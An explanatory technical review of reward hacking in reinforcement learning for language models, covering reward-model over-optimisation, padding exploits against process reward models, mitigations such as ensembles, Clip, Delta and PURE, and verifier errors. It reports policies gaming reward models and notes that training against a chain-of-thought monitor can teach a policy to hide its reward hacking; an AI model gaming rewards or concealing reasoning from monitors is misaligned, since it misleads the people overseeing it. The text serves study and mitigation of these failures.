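The gain over a single round is $b\,d\log k$. With the earlier values of $a = 1$ and $b = 0.3$, a single-round policy at $d = 20$, well past its peak, has a gold score of 2.0. The predicted score is 6.2 with two rounds and 10.3 with four. The term with $a$ doesn't change, so retraining wouldn't reduce the losses that Gao and colleagues attribute to selecting for noise.

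They didn't test this prediction, which assumes that $a$ and $b$ stay the same from round to round and that the distances can be added together. It also can't hold for very large $k$, since it would imply an unlimited gain from ever shorter rounds.

Baldo and colleagues tried a way of retraining the reward model for their counselling task that took fewer resources. They paired good responses from earlier training that showed none of the known bad habits with others that showed at least one. Adding about 15,000 such pairs to the original 30,000 comparisons barely changed the reward model's accuracy, from 78.48% to 78.61%. When they trained a policy on the new reward model, the score again rose and quality eventually fell, but the habits that emerged were mostly different.

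This result shows that fixing known exploits can leave others open. It doesn't directly test Gao and colleagues' prediction, because people didn't label the new data (the original reward model and an automatic judge chose the pairs) and there was only one round of retraining. Pan, Liang and Lin (2026) point out in *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* that the number of possible texts grows exponentially with length. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, there are $10^{50}$ sequences of ten tokens, so any set of comparisons covers only a tiny fraction of what a policy could write.

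### Ensembles and averaged models

A single reward model gives a score without indicating how uncertain that score is. *Mitigating Reward Hacking in RLHF via Bayesian Non-negative Reward Modeling* (2026) identifies this overconfidence as one of the causes of over-optimisation. Developers commonly address it with an ensemble, in which they train several reward models with different random seeds or data and combine their scores, using the mean, the lowest score, or the mean minus a penalty for disagreement. If four models give a strange text 3 points and the fifth gives it −2, the mean still rewards the text with 2 points, but using the lowest score, −2, removes the incentive to write it.

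Ensembles work less well when the models make the same mistakes. Write each model's error as a shared part $c$ plus an individual part $e_i$. If the individual parts are independent of $c$ and of one another, the error of the mean of $m$ models has variance

$$\mathrm{Var}(c) + \frac{\mathrm{Var}(e)}{m}$$

Suppose that true quality has a variance of 4, the shared error has a variance of 1, and each model's individual error has a variance of 3. By the earlier formula for normally distributed noise, half of the score gained with one model is real on average. Averaging five models raises that share to 71%, but averaging infinitely many would raise it only to 80%. Taking the lowest score doesn't remove the shared error either. If all five models overrate long answers by the same amount, the lowest score is inflated by that amount too.

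The reward models in an ensemble are likely to share errors because they usually learn from the same comparisons and often start from the same language model. In two 2024 studies cited by Baldo and colleagues, Coste and colleagues found that ensembles help against over-optimisation, while Eisenstein and colleagues concluded that they "mitigate but do not eliminate reward hacking".

An ensemble of five reward models also needs five scores for every response. Averaging the models' parameters produces a single model that takes no longer to run than any of the originals. This generally requires models that started from the same network and stayed close to it, so they are especially likely to share errors. The averaged model also gives only one score, so it can't be used to measure disagreement.

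### Correcting for length

When developers know which feature the reward model overvalues, they can subtract its effect. For length, they measure how much the score rises with each extra word across many responses and remove that amount:

$$r'(x,y) = r(x,y) - c\cdot\mathrm{length}(y)$$

Suppose a reward model's score rises by 0.2 points per 100 words, and a length correction subtracts that amount. A 300-word answer that scores 1.4 falls to 0.8, while a 100-word answer that scores 1.1 falls only to 0.9 and now ranks first. If the longer answer was better because it included a necessary warning, the correction has made a correct ranking wrong. The slope reflects both the reward model's bias and the real value of extra content, so subtracting all of it pushes the policy towards answers that are too short.

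Developers can also correct the training data or the final evaluation. Training R1's helpfulness model on length-balanced comparisons didn't stop the policy from exploiting it. Chatbot Arena, a website where users vote between answers from two anonymous models, offers a ranking with "style control", which separates the influence of length, formatting and tone from that of content. This makes the ranking fairer but doesn't stop a policy from exploiting style during training. Each correction also covers only the features that someone thought to include, and Baldo and colleagues' automatic search found 20 habits in a single counselling run.

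### Bounding the reward

Bounding limits how much an extreme score can contribute. One way is to compare each response with a fixed reference response to the same prompt and pass the difference through the logistic function:

$$\tilde r(x,y) = \sigma\big(r(x,y) - r(x,y_{\mathrm{ref}})\big)$$

This is the Bradley–Terry probability that a rater would prefer the response to the reference. Raising a response from 0 to 1 point above the reference adds 0.23 to the bounded reward, but raising it from 4 to 5 adds only 0.01, so training does little to push the policy toward very high scores. If the policy produces the earlier 1,000-point glitch 1% of the time, the glitch adds 10 points to the average raw score but only 0.005 to the average bounded reward.

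GRPO can undo much of the effect of bounding the reward, because it divides by the standard deviation of each group's rewards, which magnifies small differences again. Bounding works as intended only if the algorithm skips that division, as Dr. GRPO does. Bounding also doesn't change how responses to a prompt rank, so it has no effect on best-of-$n$ selection.

Bounding the reward also does not stop the policy from exploiting errors within the permitted range. In Ackermann and colleagues' mathematics experiment, the judge could give only 1 to 5 points, and the policy still learned to exploit it.

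### Gradient regularisation

Ackermann and colleagues propose avoiding scores that depend on fine details of the response. If adding a bracket raises the score by 2 points, the score is probably wrong, because the two responses are almost equally good. On a graph of reward against the policy's parameters, an exploit of this kind tends to appear as a narrow spike. Gradient regularisation steers training towards broad hills by penalising steep slopes:

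$$\max_\theta\ J(\theta) - \gamma\,\lVert\nabla_\theta J(\theta)\rVert^2$$

Here $J$ is the average proxy reward and $\gamma$ sets the strength of the penalty. To apply the penalty, the program computes the gradient, shifts the parameters slightly in that direction, and computes the gradient again on the same responses. The difference between the two gradients shows how quickly the gradient is changing. In one mathematics run, this raised the time for an update from 60 to 150 milliseconds, a small increase compared with the 7.4 seconds spent sampling the responses.

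The tests covered chat replies and grade-school mathematics. A reward model scored the chat replies, and the small language model acted as the judge for mathematics. The table gives the percentage of chat replies that beat a reference reply and the percentage of mathematics problems solved. "Reference resets" means replacing the reference model in the KL penalty with the current policy at regular intervals.

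| Method | Chat, 0.5B | Chat, 1.5B | Chat, 3B | Maths, 0.5B | Maths, 1.5B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before reinforcement learning | 12.8 | 20.6 | 26.3 | 3.0 | 37.5 |
| No regularisation | 12.8 | 21.7 | 44.2 | 20.7 | 1.9 |
| KL penalty | 16.9 | 27.6 | 52.8 | 24.2 | 55.5 |
| KL penalty with reference resets | 17.4 | 27.1 | 49.2 | – | – |
| Gradient regularisation | 18.5 | 29.2 | 59.2 | 41.0 | 67.8 |

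Gradient regularisation without a KL penalty came first in every column. The researchers searched for the best strength of each method, so the KL penalty didn't do worse just because it was poorly tuned. In the chat test, however, GPT-4.1 Nano both provided the preferences for the reward model and judged the final replies, so the results show how well the policies matched GPT-4.1 Nano's preferences rather than people's. When the researchers repeated the whole 1.5-billion-parameter chat experiment with different reward models, gradient regularisation led clearly with the weaker ones, but reference resets did slightly better with the strongest.

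Reference resets may work partly through the same effect. In a separate test on Reddit summaries, they raised a 1-billion-parameter model's win rate from 62.2% to 78.1%, as judged by a gold reward model. A reset also lets the policy move further from its starting point, but weakening the KL penalty didn't produce the same improvement. During these runs, the gradient shrank after the score levelled off, and the reward model became more accurate on the policy's own responses. Each reset therefore restarted training from a point where the score was more reliable.

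The theory behind gradient regularisation assumes that similar responses have similar true quality. This is reasonable for the tone of a letter but not for a calculation, where one wrong digit can spoil the answer. The proof also covers only policies that choose from a continuous range of actions, whereas language models choose discrete tokens. Ackermann and colleagues warn that a reward can be wrong over a broad region, in which case the penalty might favour the exploit. A steady bonus for longer answers could be an error of this kind, because the reward rises gradually with length.

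### Detecting exploitation without a gold score

Since the reward rises either way, developers have to look for changes in the policy's responses. They can run each saved version on the same unseen prompts and count opening words, repeated phrases and average length, which would have exposed both "Okay" and "galactic". Testing abilities that the reward doesn't cover, as DeepSeek did with Codeforces, also helps, although a drop in those scores may have other causes.

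The size of the policy gradient is another possible warning sign. When Ackermann and colleagues trained a policy on mathematics without regularisation, the gradient grew as the policy began to exploit the judge. But it also jumped after each reference reset, when the policy was learning quickly, so a jump alone doesn't prove exploitation. An exploit might also produce no jump if the reward around it changes only gradually as the policy changes.

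A language model can search for patterns that nobody thought to include in a phrase count. In Dynalize, a method from Baldo and colleagues, a large model reads 32 responses every five training steps. It is also given their scores and told which ones training is making more likely, and it describes any bad habit that appears across different prompts. A smaller model then checks every training response for the listed habits, and the program subtracts 0.5 points for each habit found.

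With these penalties, the counselling policy peaked at 3.92 on MindEval and ended at 3.80, so even its final version beat the best one trained on the reward model alone. The story policy peaked at 62.1 and ended at 60.5. The reward model scored both policies lower than their unpenalised counterparts. GLM 5.2 both wrote the penalties and judged the MindEval conversations, which could have favoured the method, but the advantage was similar with Kimi K3 as the judge. The method can penalise only habits that are already visible in the responses. "Okay" spread just as fast as in the unpenalised run until a penalty for it took effect.

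*Adversarial Reward Auditing for Active Detection and Mitigation of Reward Hacking* (2026) proposes looking for exploits before the main training. One policy searches for responses that fool a frozen reward model, while a second model, the auditor, learns to recognise them from the reward model's internal activity. During the main training, the auditor reduces the reward for responses that look like exploits. The auditor is trained on the exploits that the first policy found, so it may miss new kinds.

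People reading the responses can notice problems that evaluations and user tests miss. Before the GPT-4o release, some of OpenAI's expert testers reported that the model's behaviour felt slightly off. The company had no specific test for sycophancy, and it went ahead because its evaluations and user tests looked good. It has since said it will block a release over such concerns, even when the user tests are positive.

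## How models exploit process reward models, and what reduces it

Reinforcement learning normally adds up the step scores from a process reward model (PRM). Suppose a PRM gives 0.9 to any step without a mistake. A correct two-step solution then earns 1.8, while ten steps that only restate the question earn 9.

A bonus for the correct final answer removes this incentive only if it exceeds the total reward from all the steps a policy could add. With a bonus of 5, the correct solution earns 6.8, and padding still earns more. Even low-scoring steps add up, because a PRM that outputs the probability that a step is correct never gives a negative score. At 0.15 points each, 34 nonsense steps earn 5.1, slightly more than the bonus.

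### Padding despite an answer check

In *On Designing Effective RL Reward at Training Time for LLM Reasoning*, Gao, Xu and colleagues (2024) saw this happen with a bonus of that size. (This is a different group from the Gao and colleagues who studied over-optimisation.) They used PPO to train Qwen2-1.5B-Instruct, a small language model, on mathematics questions with known answers. Every run included the bonus. Some runs added the score of an outcome reward model (ORM), and others added the step scores of a PRM trained on labels from the Math-Shepherd method.

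The table gives the percentage of MATH test problems solved. In greedy decoding, the model always writes the most probable next token, while in sampling it draws each token at random according to the probabilities it assigns. The last three rows give results for the corrections they proposed.

| Reward | Greedy | Sampling |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 24.90 | 16.79 |
| Answer check only | 30.58 | 27.05 |
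| + ORM score | 30.57 | 27.12 |
| + PRM scores, after 1 of 5 passes through the data | 11.16 | 14.68 |
| + normalised PRM scores, after 2 passes | 29.66 | 27.14 |
| + normalised PRM scores, after 5 passes | 12.36 | 12.84 |
| + PRM scores with Clip | 30.30 | 28.40 |
| + PRM scores with Delta | 30.68 | 27.96 |
| + PRM scores with Clip and Delta | 31.44 | 28.20 |

The ORM made no difference. Gao, Xu and colleagues suggest this is because an ORM only estimates whether the answer is correct, which the program already determines. That seems right for tasks with a reliable check, but it isn't a reason to avoid ORMs where no check exists.

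Training on the plain PRM scores cut the model's accuracy to less than half of what it was before training. In one response, the first five steps looked like a solution and scored between 0.93 and 0.98. After them came a long series of "steps" that were each a single word, such as "ready" or "nothing", or an emoji. The PRM gave the filler steps shown low scores of 0.12 to 0.20, but the scores were added up, so the filler still increased the response's total reward, which came to 146.

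Normalising the step scores, as in *DeepSeekMath*, only delayed the decline. Subtracting the mean should make low-scoring filler reduce the total, but an easy step that scores above the mean still adds to it.

*Linking Process to Outcome* (2025) reports similar padding, scoring how repetitive responses are from 0 to 1. With an ordinary PRM, the reward rose quickly while accuracy fell, and the repetition score came close to 1. The paper's own method, which ties each step's reward to the final outcome, resisted this.

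The exploit also occurs outside mathematics. *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback* (2026) describes training a generative reward model to write critiques that resemble human ones. The reward first measured recall, the share of the human critic's points that the model also made, and the model learned to write far too many critiques. The reward was then changed to F1, which also penalises points that match none of the human critic's. After longer training, the model repeated identical critiques, and its process reward rose while its outcome reward fell. The researchers then instructed the judge, which compared the model's critiques with the human ones, to check for repetition first.

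### Clip and Delta

Subtracting a penalty for each step or dividing the total by the number of steps doesn't reliably correct for length. Gao, Xu and colleagues tested both methods on solutions padded with nonsense steps, repeated middle steps or repeated final sentences. With the penalty, all three kinds of padding could still raise the score. Dividing by the number of steps failed when the last sentence was repeated often enough. Adding high-scoring steps can raise an average even when the original steps stay the same. For example, a solution with step scores of 0.9, 0.9 and 0.5 averages 0.77, and ten more steps at 0.9 raise that to 0.87.

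Their first proposal, Clip, subtracts a threshold $\eta$ from each step's score $p_k$ and sets anything above zero to zero:

$$r_k = \min(p_k - \eta,\ 0)$$

With $\eta = 0.8$, a step that scores 0.9 gets 0, and a nonsense step that scores 0.13 gets −0.67. Padding a solution with harmless steps therefore no longer raises its reward, and padding it with low-scoring steps lowers it. A good solution gets a process reward of zero regardless of its length, so the answer check is used to distinguish correct solutions from incorrect ones.

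The second proposal, Delta, replaces each step's score with the difference between it and the next one. For a solution with $K$ steps,

$$r_k = \begin{cases} p_k - p_{k+1} & \text{if } k < K-1 \\ p_{K-1} & \text{if } k = K-1 \\ 0 & \text{if } k = K \end{cases}$$

The last step gets no process reward because the answer check already covers it. To find the total reward from step $k$ onwards, add up the differences:

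$$(p_k - p_{k+1}) + (p_{k+1} - p_{k+2}) + \dots + (p_{K-2} - p_{K-1}) + p_{K-1} = p_k$$

Every score after $p_k$ is subtracted once and added once, so it cancels. The total for the whole solution is $p_1$, the score of the first step, which can't exceed 1. The ten harmless steps now earn 0.9, the same as the correct two-step solution, so the correct solution's bonus of 5 gives it the higher reward.

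The policy gradient credits each step with the rewards that come after it, so Delta in effect credits each step with its own PRM score and not with the scores of later steps. If a solution's four steps score 0.9, 0.8, 0.2 and 0.1, the first three get credit of 0.9, 0.8 and 0.2, plus whatever the answer check gives the whole solution. A good first step therefore no longer loses its PRM credit because of a late mistake.

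Delta probably still leaves an incentive to favor easy steps over difficult ones. If an easy remark scores 0.9 and a difficult but necessary step scores 0.7, Delta gives more credit to the remark. Clip removes the part of that difference above the threshold, which may be why combining Clip and Delta gave the highest greedy accuracy.

Gao, Xu and colleagues then trained six Qwen models, with 1.5 or 7 billion parameters, using either the answer check alone or the answer check plus the process reward with Clip and Delta. On MATH, adding the process reward changed greedy accuracy by between −0.4 and +0.9 percentage points and raised sampling accuracy by 0.4 to 1.8 points across the six models. Training with both rewards took the strongest model, Qwen2.5-Math-7B-Instruct, from 83.30% to 83.38% with greedy decoding and from 52.76% to 81.22% with sampling, but the answer check alone had already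 raised sampling accuracy to 79.95%. On the easier GSM8K test, the same model reached 95.07% with sampling whether or not training included the process reward. The two corrections stop the collapse, but using a PRM adds little accuracy in these results.

### Scoring a solution by its weakest step

Cheng, Qiao and colleagues (2025), in *Stop Summation*, attribute the exploitation to summing step scores. They point out that when developers use a PRM to select among finished solutions, they often rank each solution by its lowest step score, whereas training maximises the sum. Their method, PURE, uses the minimum in training too. Every step up to and including the weakest one gets the weakest step's score as its return, and later steps get zero. Adding a step can never raise the minimum, so a model gains no reward by padding its solution.

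In practice, the program multiplies each step's score $r_i$ by a weight that is largest for the lowest scores:

$$r_i^{*} = \frac{e^{-r_i/T}}{\sum_j e^{-r_j/T}}\; r_i$$

It then adds up the weighted scores as usual. With scores of 0.9, 0.2 and 0.9 and $T = 0.1$, the value used in training, the weighted scores are about 0.001, 0.200 and 0.001, so their sum is very close to the minimum score of 0.2.

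A nine-step response from one of their training runs shows the difference. The problem was to rotate a complex number about a point. The first three steps only planned the solution, and the other six carried it out, with several mistakes. This PRM gives negative scores to steps it classifies as wrong. The advantages exclude the baseline and the KL penalty, and the last column uses a milder weighting, with $T = 1$.

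| Step | PRM score | Advantage with summed scores | Advantage with PURE |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (planning) | 0.97 | 2.54 | −0.14 |
| 2 (planning) | 0.75 | 1.57 | −0.19 |
| 3 (planning) | 0.99 | 0.82 | −0.23 |
| 4 | 0.90 | −0.17 | −0.27 |
| 5 | −0.53 | −1.07 | −0.32 |
| 6 | 0.70 | −0.54 | −0.21 |
| 7 | −0.70 | −1.24 | −0.25 |
| 8 | −0.22 | −0.54 | −0.08 |
| 9 | −0.32 | −0.32 | −0.05 |

Training on summed scores makes planning steps much more likely and every attempt to carry out the plan less likely. PURE makes all nine steps somewhat less likely, as checking the final answer would for a wrong solution, and lowers the probability most for step 5, where the first mistake occurs.

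### Only thinking, one step, no steps

Cheng and colleagues trained their PRM on PRM800K, a human-labelled dataset. The PRM slightly outperformed the previous best on ProcessBench, which tests whether a model can find the first error in a solution, but their policies still learned to exploit it in three ways.

In the **only thinking** exploit, a policy trained on summed step scores learned to plan without solving. Asked to compute a sum of three trigonometric terms, it wrote seven headed sections on which identities to apply and never substituted any numbers. Training collapsed at step 25, even in a run that included some answer checks. By step 80, the average score on five mathematics benchmarks had fallen to about 30%, from 39.5% before training.

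The policy learned to write its solutions as a single step because of how an early version of the program used the baseline. The program subtracted the average step reward of the other responses from every step. If that average is 0.1 and two responses each have a total process reward of 0.8, a response with eight steps ends at zero, while a response with one step keeps 0.7. The program treated blank lines as the boundaries between steps, so the policy stopped writing them. In one example, it put a whole geometry solution into one step and got the wrong answer. Cheng and colleagues fixed this with a baseline that doesn't depend on the number of steps.

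The policy answered mathematics problems without any solution steps, writing "Thank you.", "Happy Birthday." or nothing at all. The PRM reads from left to right, so it scores each step without seeing what, if anything, follows. "Thank you." contains no mathematical error and could be the opening of a solution. In the graphed run that relied on the PRM alone, this began around training step 270, even with the weakest-step rule. The process reward rose while the share of correct answers fell sharply.

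The weakest-step rule probably adds to this last problem, because an extra step can lower the score but never raise it, so the safest response has as few steps as possible. Cheng and colleagues saw this kind of exploitation in every run that used the PRM alone, and they call it inevitable with current PRMs of this design.

A simple format rule would reject an empty response, so this exploit may not be inevitable. *ScalePRM* (Rahman, Gorantla and colleagues, 2025) gives a reward of zero unless the response contains exactly one marked answer with nothing after it. Its generative PRM judges each step in writing, then gives the whole solution a verdict of 1 or 0. When that verdict is the entire reward, padding the solution can't raise the reward above 1.

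Rahman and colleagues also tried a reward that is 60% verdict and 40% the fraction of steps judged correct. A wrong solution with four correct steps out of five scores 0.32, and adding 20 harmless steps raises that to 0.384. This small gain matters because they trained with GRPO, which magnifies small differences when every solution in a group is wrong. They report that policies also learned exploits specific to generative PRMs, so changing the PRM's design doesn't end the problem.

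### Mixing in answer checks, and the collapse at step 365

Cheng and colleagues compared three rewards, using the weakest-step rule where it applied. The first used only the PRM, and the second used only an answer check. The third used the PRM on all the problems, about 8,000, and added an answer check on a random tenth of them. The table gives average accuracy on the five benchmarks.

| Starting model | Before training | PRM only | Answer check only | Mixture |
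|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 38.6 | 45.6 | 43.8 | 47.6 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 39.5 | 49.3 | 48.3 | 53.3 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 33.5 | 40.3 | 40.6 | 43.3 |

The runs with a PRM also reached the same accuracy as the answer-check runs in about 30% of the steps. Training with the mixture was stable, so about 800 known answers seem to have been enough to limit the exploits.

Two details weaken these results. The scores come from the best version saved during each run, so the PRM-only column doesn't show performance after the policy began to exploit the PRM. The largest average, 53.3%, also depends on AMC23, a test of only 40 problems. The model with that average solved 82.5% of them when trained with the mixture, and 60% with either of the other two rewards. Without AMC23, its averages are 46.0% with the mixture, 45.4% with the PRM and 45.3% with the answer check. The mixture's lead on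 the other two models doesn't depend on AMC23.

The mixture also failed in a run on Qwen2.5-7B with the process rewards doubled, where training collapsed at step 365. Up to step 360, wrong responses were longer and more repetitive than correct ones, but this did no visible harm to training. At step 361, the model first produced long, highly repetitive responses with correct answers. These received full reward from the answer check, and within five updates rewards and accuracy dropped sharply.

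Cheng and colleagues conclude that these responses caused the collapse. They tried using a program to detect repeated text and giving those responses no reward, but the policy switched to repeating itself in near-synonyms and training still collapsed. The timing supports their explanation, though a single run can't show whether doubling the process rewards triggered the collapse. Both the PRM and the answer check were at fault, since the PRM's training data contained no examples of endless repetition and the answer check evaluated only the answer.

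### A solution that corrects its own mistake

The weakest-step rule suits a finished proof, which fails if any step fails. But reasoning models also write down attempts that they later abandon. Suppose that in the earlier problem of the fraction equal to 2/5, the policy makes the same mistake in line 4 and gets $5x = 6x - 7$. It finds $x = 7$, puts that back into the fraction, gets 7/14 instead of 2/5, expands the bracket again and reaches the correct answer of 14.

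The table compares this solution with three others under each rule, using invented PRM scores of 0.9 for a sound step and 0.1 for a wrong one. For simplicity, the corrected solution has one wrong step followed by three sound ones, and the uncorrected solution ends with two wrong steps. Clip uses a threshold of 0.8.

| Solution | Sum | Average | Clip | Delta | Weakest step |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
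| Correct, 2 steps | 1.8 | 0.90 | 0 | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| Padded, 10 steps | 9.0 | 0.90 | 0 | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| Mistake, then corrected, 7 steps | 5.5 | 0.79 | −0.7 | 0.9 | 0.1 |
| Mistake, not corrected, 5 steps | 2.9 | 0.58 | −1.4 | 0.9 | 0.1 |

The weakest-step rule gives the corrected solution the same score as the one that ends in a wrong answer. The steps that made the correction get a return of zero because they come after the weakest step. The process reward therefore does little to teach the policy to check its work on problems where it usually makes some mistake. An answer check would distinguish the two solutions, but nine tenths of the problems in the mixture had none. Delta's totals are all equal, but it credits each step with its own score, so the correction gets 0.9 and the mistake gets 0.1.

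All of this assumes that the PRM can recognise a sound correction. PRM800K's labellers mostly stopped at the first wrong step, so the dataset contains few labelled corrections for a PRM to learn from.

Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) also argue, in *Step-GRPO*, that the minimum can give too much weight to detours. They instead propose a weighted average that favours early steps and steps with high scores, divided by a factor that grows slowly with the number of steps. For four steps with scores of 0.9, 0.9, 0.1 and 0.9, their formula gives the low-scoring step about 1% of the weight.

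That tolerates a detour, but it would also tolerate a mistake that ruined the answer. Li and colleagues rely on a separate reward for correct answers to discourage such mistakes. In their comparison on a 1.5-billion-parameter model, the weighted average gave better accuracy and shorter responses than the minimum, the plain average or the maximum, and the maximum barely improved the model. The shorter responses may be due more to dividing by length than to the weighting.

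### Whether to score the reasoning at all

Lightman and colleagues, who produced the labels used to train PURE's PRM, argue that process supervision rewards a model for reasoning in ways that people endorse. Uesato and colleagues' study offers some support. *Enhancing Large Language Model Reasoning with Reward Models* (Liu, Xu and colleagues, 2025) reports that in that study, selecting solutions with a PRM instead of an ORM hardly changed the rate of wrong answers (14.1% against 14.8%) but reduced the rate of reasoning mistakes from 4.4% to 3.5%. This matters when someone, such as a student, relies on the reasoning as well as the answer.

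In their survey, Liu and colleagues describe the need for PRMs in reinforcement learning as unsettled. DeepSeek gave up on them for R1. Theoretical work by Jia and colleagues, cited in the survey, found that outcome rewards can be as data-efficient as step rewards if the training data covers enough of the possible solutions. PRIME showed that a model trained only on outcomes can supply token-level rewards. Liu and colleagues consider it unclear whether PRMs have a fundamental weakness or developers have yet to find the right way to use them.

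Even a PRM that works well may make a model's written reasoning, or chain of thought, less useful to developers who read it for signs that the model is cheating or misunderstanding its task. A reward on that text changes what the model writes, but not always what it does. If a scorer penalises a policy for writing that it will special-case the tests, the policy earns the same reward whether it stops special-casing them or only stops mentioning it. Liu and colleagues cite research by Baker and colleagues, who included a chain-of-thought monitor in the training objective, and note that the policy may learn to hide its reward hacking instead of giving it up.

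A PRM that checks algebra isn't designed to detect misconduct, so it may put less pressure of this kind on the reasoning than a monitor would. But it still rewards reasoning for looking sound, and as a policy gets better at producing such reasoning, readers who rely on the same cues as the PRM can learn less from it.

OpenAI stated in September 2026 that its automated graders do not see the chain of thought. The graders therefore cannot directly reward reasoning that merely looks good, but they also cannot give feedback on individual steps. Training can still affect the reasoning indirectly, as in Baldo and colleagues' story-writing run, where habits spread to reasoning that the reward model never scored.

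## Rule-based rewards: what a fixed check can and cannot judge

Several of the training runs described so far also used a program to check final answers, which limited how far the policy could exploit a learned scorer. A rule-based reward is a score that such a program computes from the prompt $x$, the response $y$ and usually some reference material $z$, such as an answer key or a set of tests:

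$$r = f(x, y, z)$$

Developers write $f$ before training begins, and no part of it is learned from examples. Researchers call training on such checks reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) and the checking program a verifier. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026) surveys 58 studies of verifier errors and their effects on training.

### Common kinds of rule

An answer matcher first extracts the final answer from the response, for example by looking for a box around it. It then removes differences such as spacing and compares the result with the answer key. For the earlier problem about the fraction equal to 2/5, "14", "14.0" and "x = 14" should all count as correct. The choice of extraction method alone can move a model's score on the MATH test by up to 10 percentage points, according to Gupta and Joshi.

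For programming tasks, the verifier compiles the response and runs it on inputs with known outputs. The reward may require every test to pass, or be the fraction that pass. Running code needs no reward model in memory, but it can be slow. *DeepSeek-R1 incentivizes reasoning in LLMs through reinforcement learning* reports in its supplement that DeepSeek computed rule-based rewards while other parts of the training program were running, to hide the delay.

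A format check covers only layout, such as whether the reasoning is between the required tags. A language-consistency rule measures the share of words in the target language. DeepSeek added one when training R1 because its predecessor had mixed English and Chinese within the same chain of reasoning. If 900 of 1,000 words are in the target language, the response earns 0.9 in addition to its other rewards. *DeepSeek-R1* reports that the rule slightly lowered the model's performance, and that the developers kept it because people found the reasoning easier to read.

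Length limits also act as rules, even when nobody intended them to judge quality. A response that reaches the limit before giving an answer normally fails the answer check, however good its reasoning. Work cited by Gupta and Joshi found that penalising these truncated responses adds noise to the reward. Leaving them out of the update helped when the limit was short but not when it was long.

### DeepSeek-R1-Zero

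The best-known model trained on rules alone is DeepSeek-R1-Zero. Its developers started from a base model that had learned only to predict text, and they skipped the usual stage of imitating example solutions. The reward was

$$r = r_{\text{accuracy}} + r_{\text{format}}$$

with equal weight on the two terms. The accuracy term came from an answer matcher or a test suite, and the format term from a check for the tags around the reasoning.

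If correctness and format are each worth 1 point and the matcher can read answers outside the required format, a wrong answer in the right format earns as much as a correct answer in the wrong format. If all 16 responses to a hard problem are wrong and one of them also lacks the required tags, that response gets an advantage of −3.87 and each of the others gets 0.26, so the update makes 15 wrong answers more likely. The effect disappears once every response follows the format, because the format term then cancels out.

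*DeepSeek-R1* reports that the model's average accuracy on AIME 2024, a mathematics competition, rose from 15.6% to 77.9% during training. Taking the most common of 16 answers raised it to 86.7%. Accuracy jumped at step 8,200, when the developers increased the length limit from 32,768 to 65,536 tokens. Responses grew longer throughout training, although the reward had no term for length.

AIME suits rule-based rewards unusually well because every answer is a whole number from 0 to 999. There are few ways to write each answer, and a random guess is right about one time in a thousand.

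### DeepSeek's case against learned rewards

DeepSeek's developers chose not to use a learned reward model for reasoning tasks because they had observed that policies exploit such models in large-scale training. They also argued that retraining the models takes substantial computation and complicates the rest of the process. They objected to process reward models (PRMs) because it is hard to define a step in general reasoning and hard to label whether a step is correct.

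The first premise is well supported for scorers that stay fixed during training. Cheng and colleagues saw exploitation in every run that used a PRM alone. But DeepSeek's graph of reward hacking comes from the helpfulness model, which scored everyday requests rather than reasoning. Learned scorers also differ in how easily a policy can exploit them, as the verifier results below show.

The resources needed for retraining depend on where the new labels come from. PRIME kept updating its PRM on the results of answer checks and still reached the same training reward sooner than training with answer checks alone. That result came from a 7-billion-parameter model, and the saving might not carry over to a model as large as R1-Zero's base model, which has 671 billion parameters. PRIME also needs a rule to supply its labels, so it doesn't help with tasks that lack one.

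Defining a step is difficult only for scorers that divide a response into steps. Outcome reward models don't divide responses this way, and PRIME scores tokens. Labelling, however, seems to be hard even for careful human annotators. Gupta and Joshi cite an estimate from *DeepSeekMath* that about 20% of the labels in PRM800K are wrong.

R1-Zero's results show that rule-based rewards were enough to train a strong base model on problems with checkable answers. They don't show that a learned reward would have failed, since testing that would require a matching run with one. R1-Zero's reasoning was also hard to read and switched between languages, and the model was weak at writing and open-ended questions, but none of these weaknesses affected its rule-based reward.

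### Correct answers that a verifier rejects

A verifier can accept a wrong response (a false positive) or reject a correct one (a false negative). *Before the Model Learns the Bug* (2026) defines the false-positive rate as the share of wrong responses accepted and the false-negative rate as the share of correct responses rejected. Many studies instead report precision, the share of accepted responses that are correct, and recall, the share of correct responses that are accepted.

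In *From Accuracy to Robustness*, Huang, Zeng and colleagues (2025) tested three widely used answer matchers on responses to problems from four mathematics datasets. They used GPT-4o to label which responses were correct, and its labels agreed closely with those of human judges on a sample of 1,000. All three matchers had precision above 99%, but their recall averaged only 86% and fell to 78% on the hardest dataset. If half of 1,000 responses are correct, a matcher with average recall would reject 70 correct responses and accept about four wrong ones.

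The rejected answers are often equivalent to the key but written differently, such as "180 minutes" for "3 hours" or 90° for $0.5\pi$. *TinyV* (2025) traces most false negatives to ordinary words in either the response or the answer key. Of the 226,000 rejected responses that study audited, 38.5% were correct, according to Gupta and Joshi's summary. This is a share of rejected responses, so it doesn't conflict with the 14% of correct responses that Huang and colleagues' matchers missed.

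Small details of a verifier's configuration can greatly affect which answers it accepts. Xin (2026), in an audit also covered by Gupta and Joshi, rewrote reference answers in mathematically equivalent forms and tested four configurations of common verifiers on them. One accepted 95.2% of the rewrites and another only 53.8%. Spaces and punctuation caused 93% of one configuration's failures on answers it was supposed to handle. Xin also found that one verifier consistently accepted answers that were off by one when the correct answer was 10,000 or more. A tolerance for small relative errors would explain this, because an error of 1 in 10,000 is 0.01%.

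False negatives do the most harm on hard problems. If only one of 16 responses is correct and the matcher rejects it, every response scores zero and the policy learns nothing from its one success. Huang and colleagues found that rule-based matchers had lower recall on responses from stronger reasoning models, which solve more of the problems with complicated answers. On general science questions, recall fell below 60%.

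Policies can partly adapt to a verifier that rejects answers because of their form, since responses in an accepted form receive higher rewards. Gupta and Joshi describe policies that learned to put their answers in a box, and one that switched to Chinese because the verifier rejected answers in English.

### Replacing the matcher with a model

A language model can recognise that 180 minutes and 3 hours are the same, but it also makes errors. Huang and colleagues gave several models only the responses that a rule-based matcher had not accepted. A general 7-billion-parameter reasoning model found 59% of the correct responses among these, with a precision of 79%. The best specialised verifier found 86%, with a precision of 90%.

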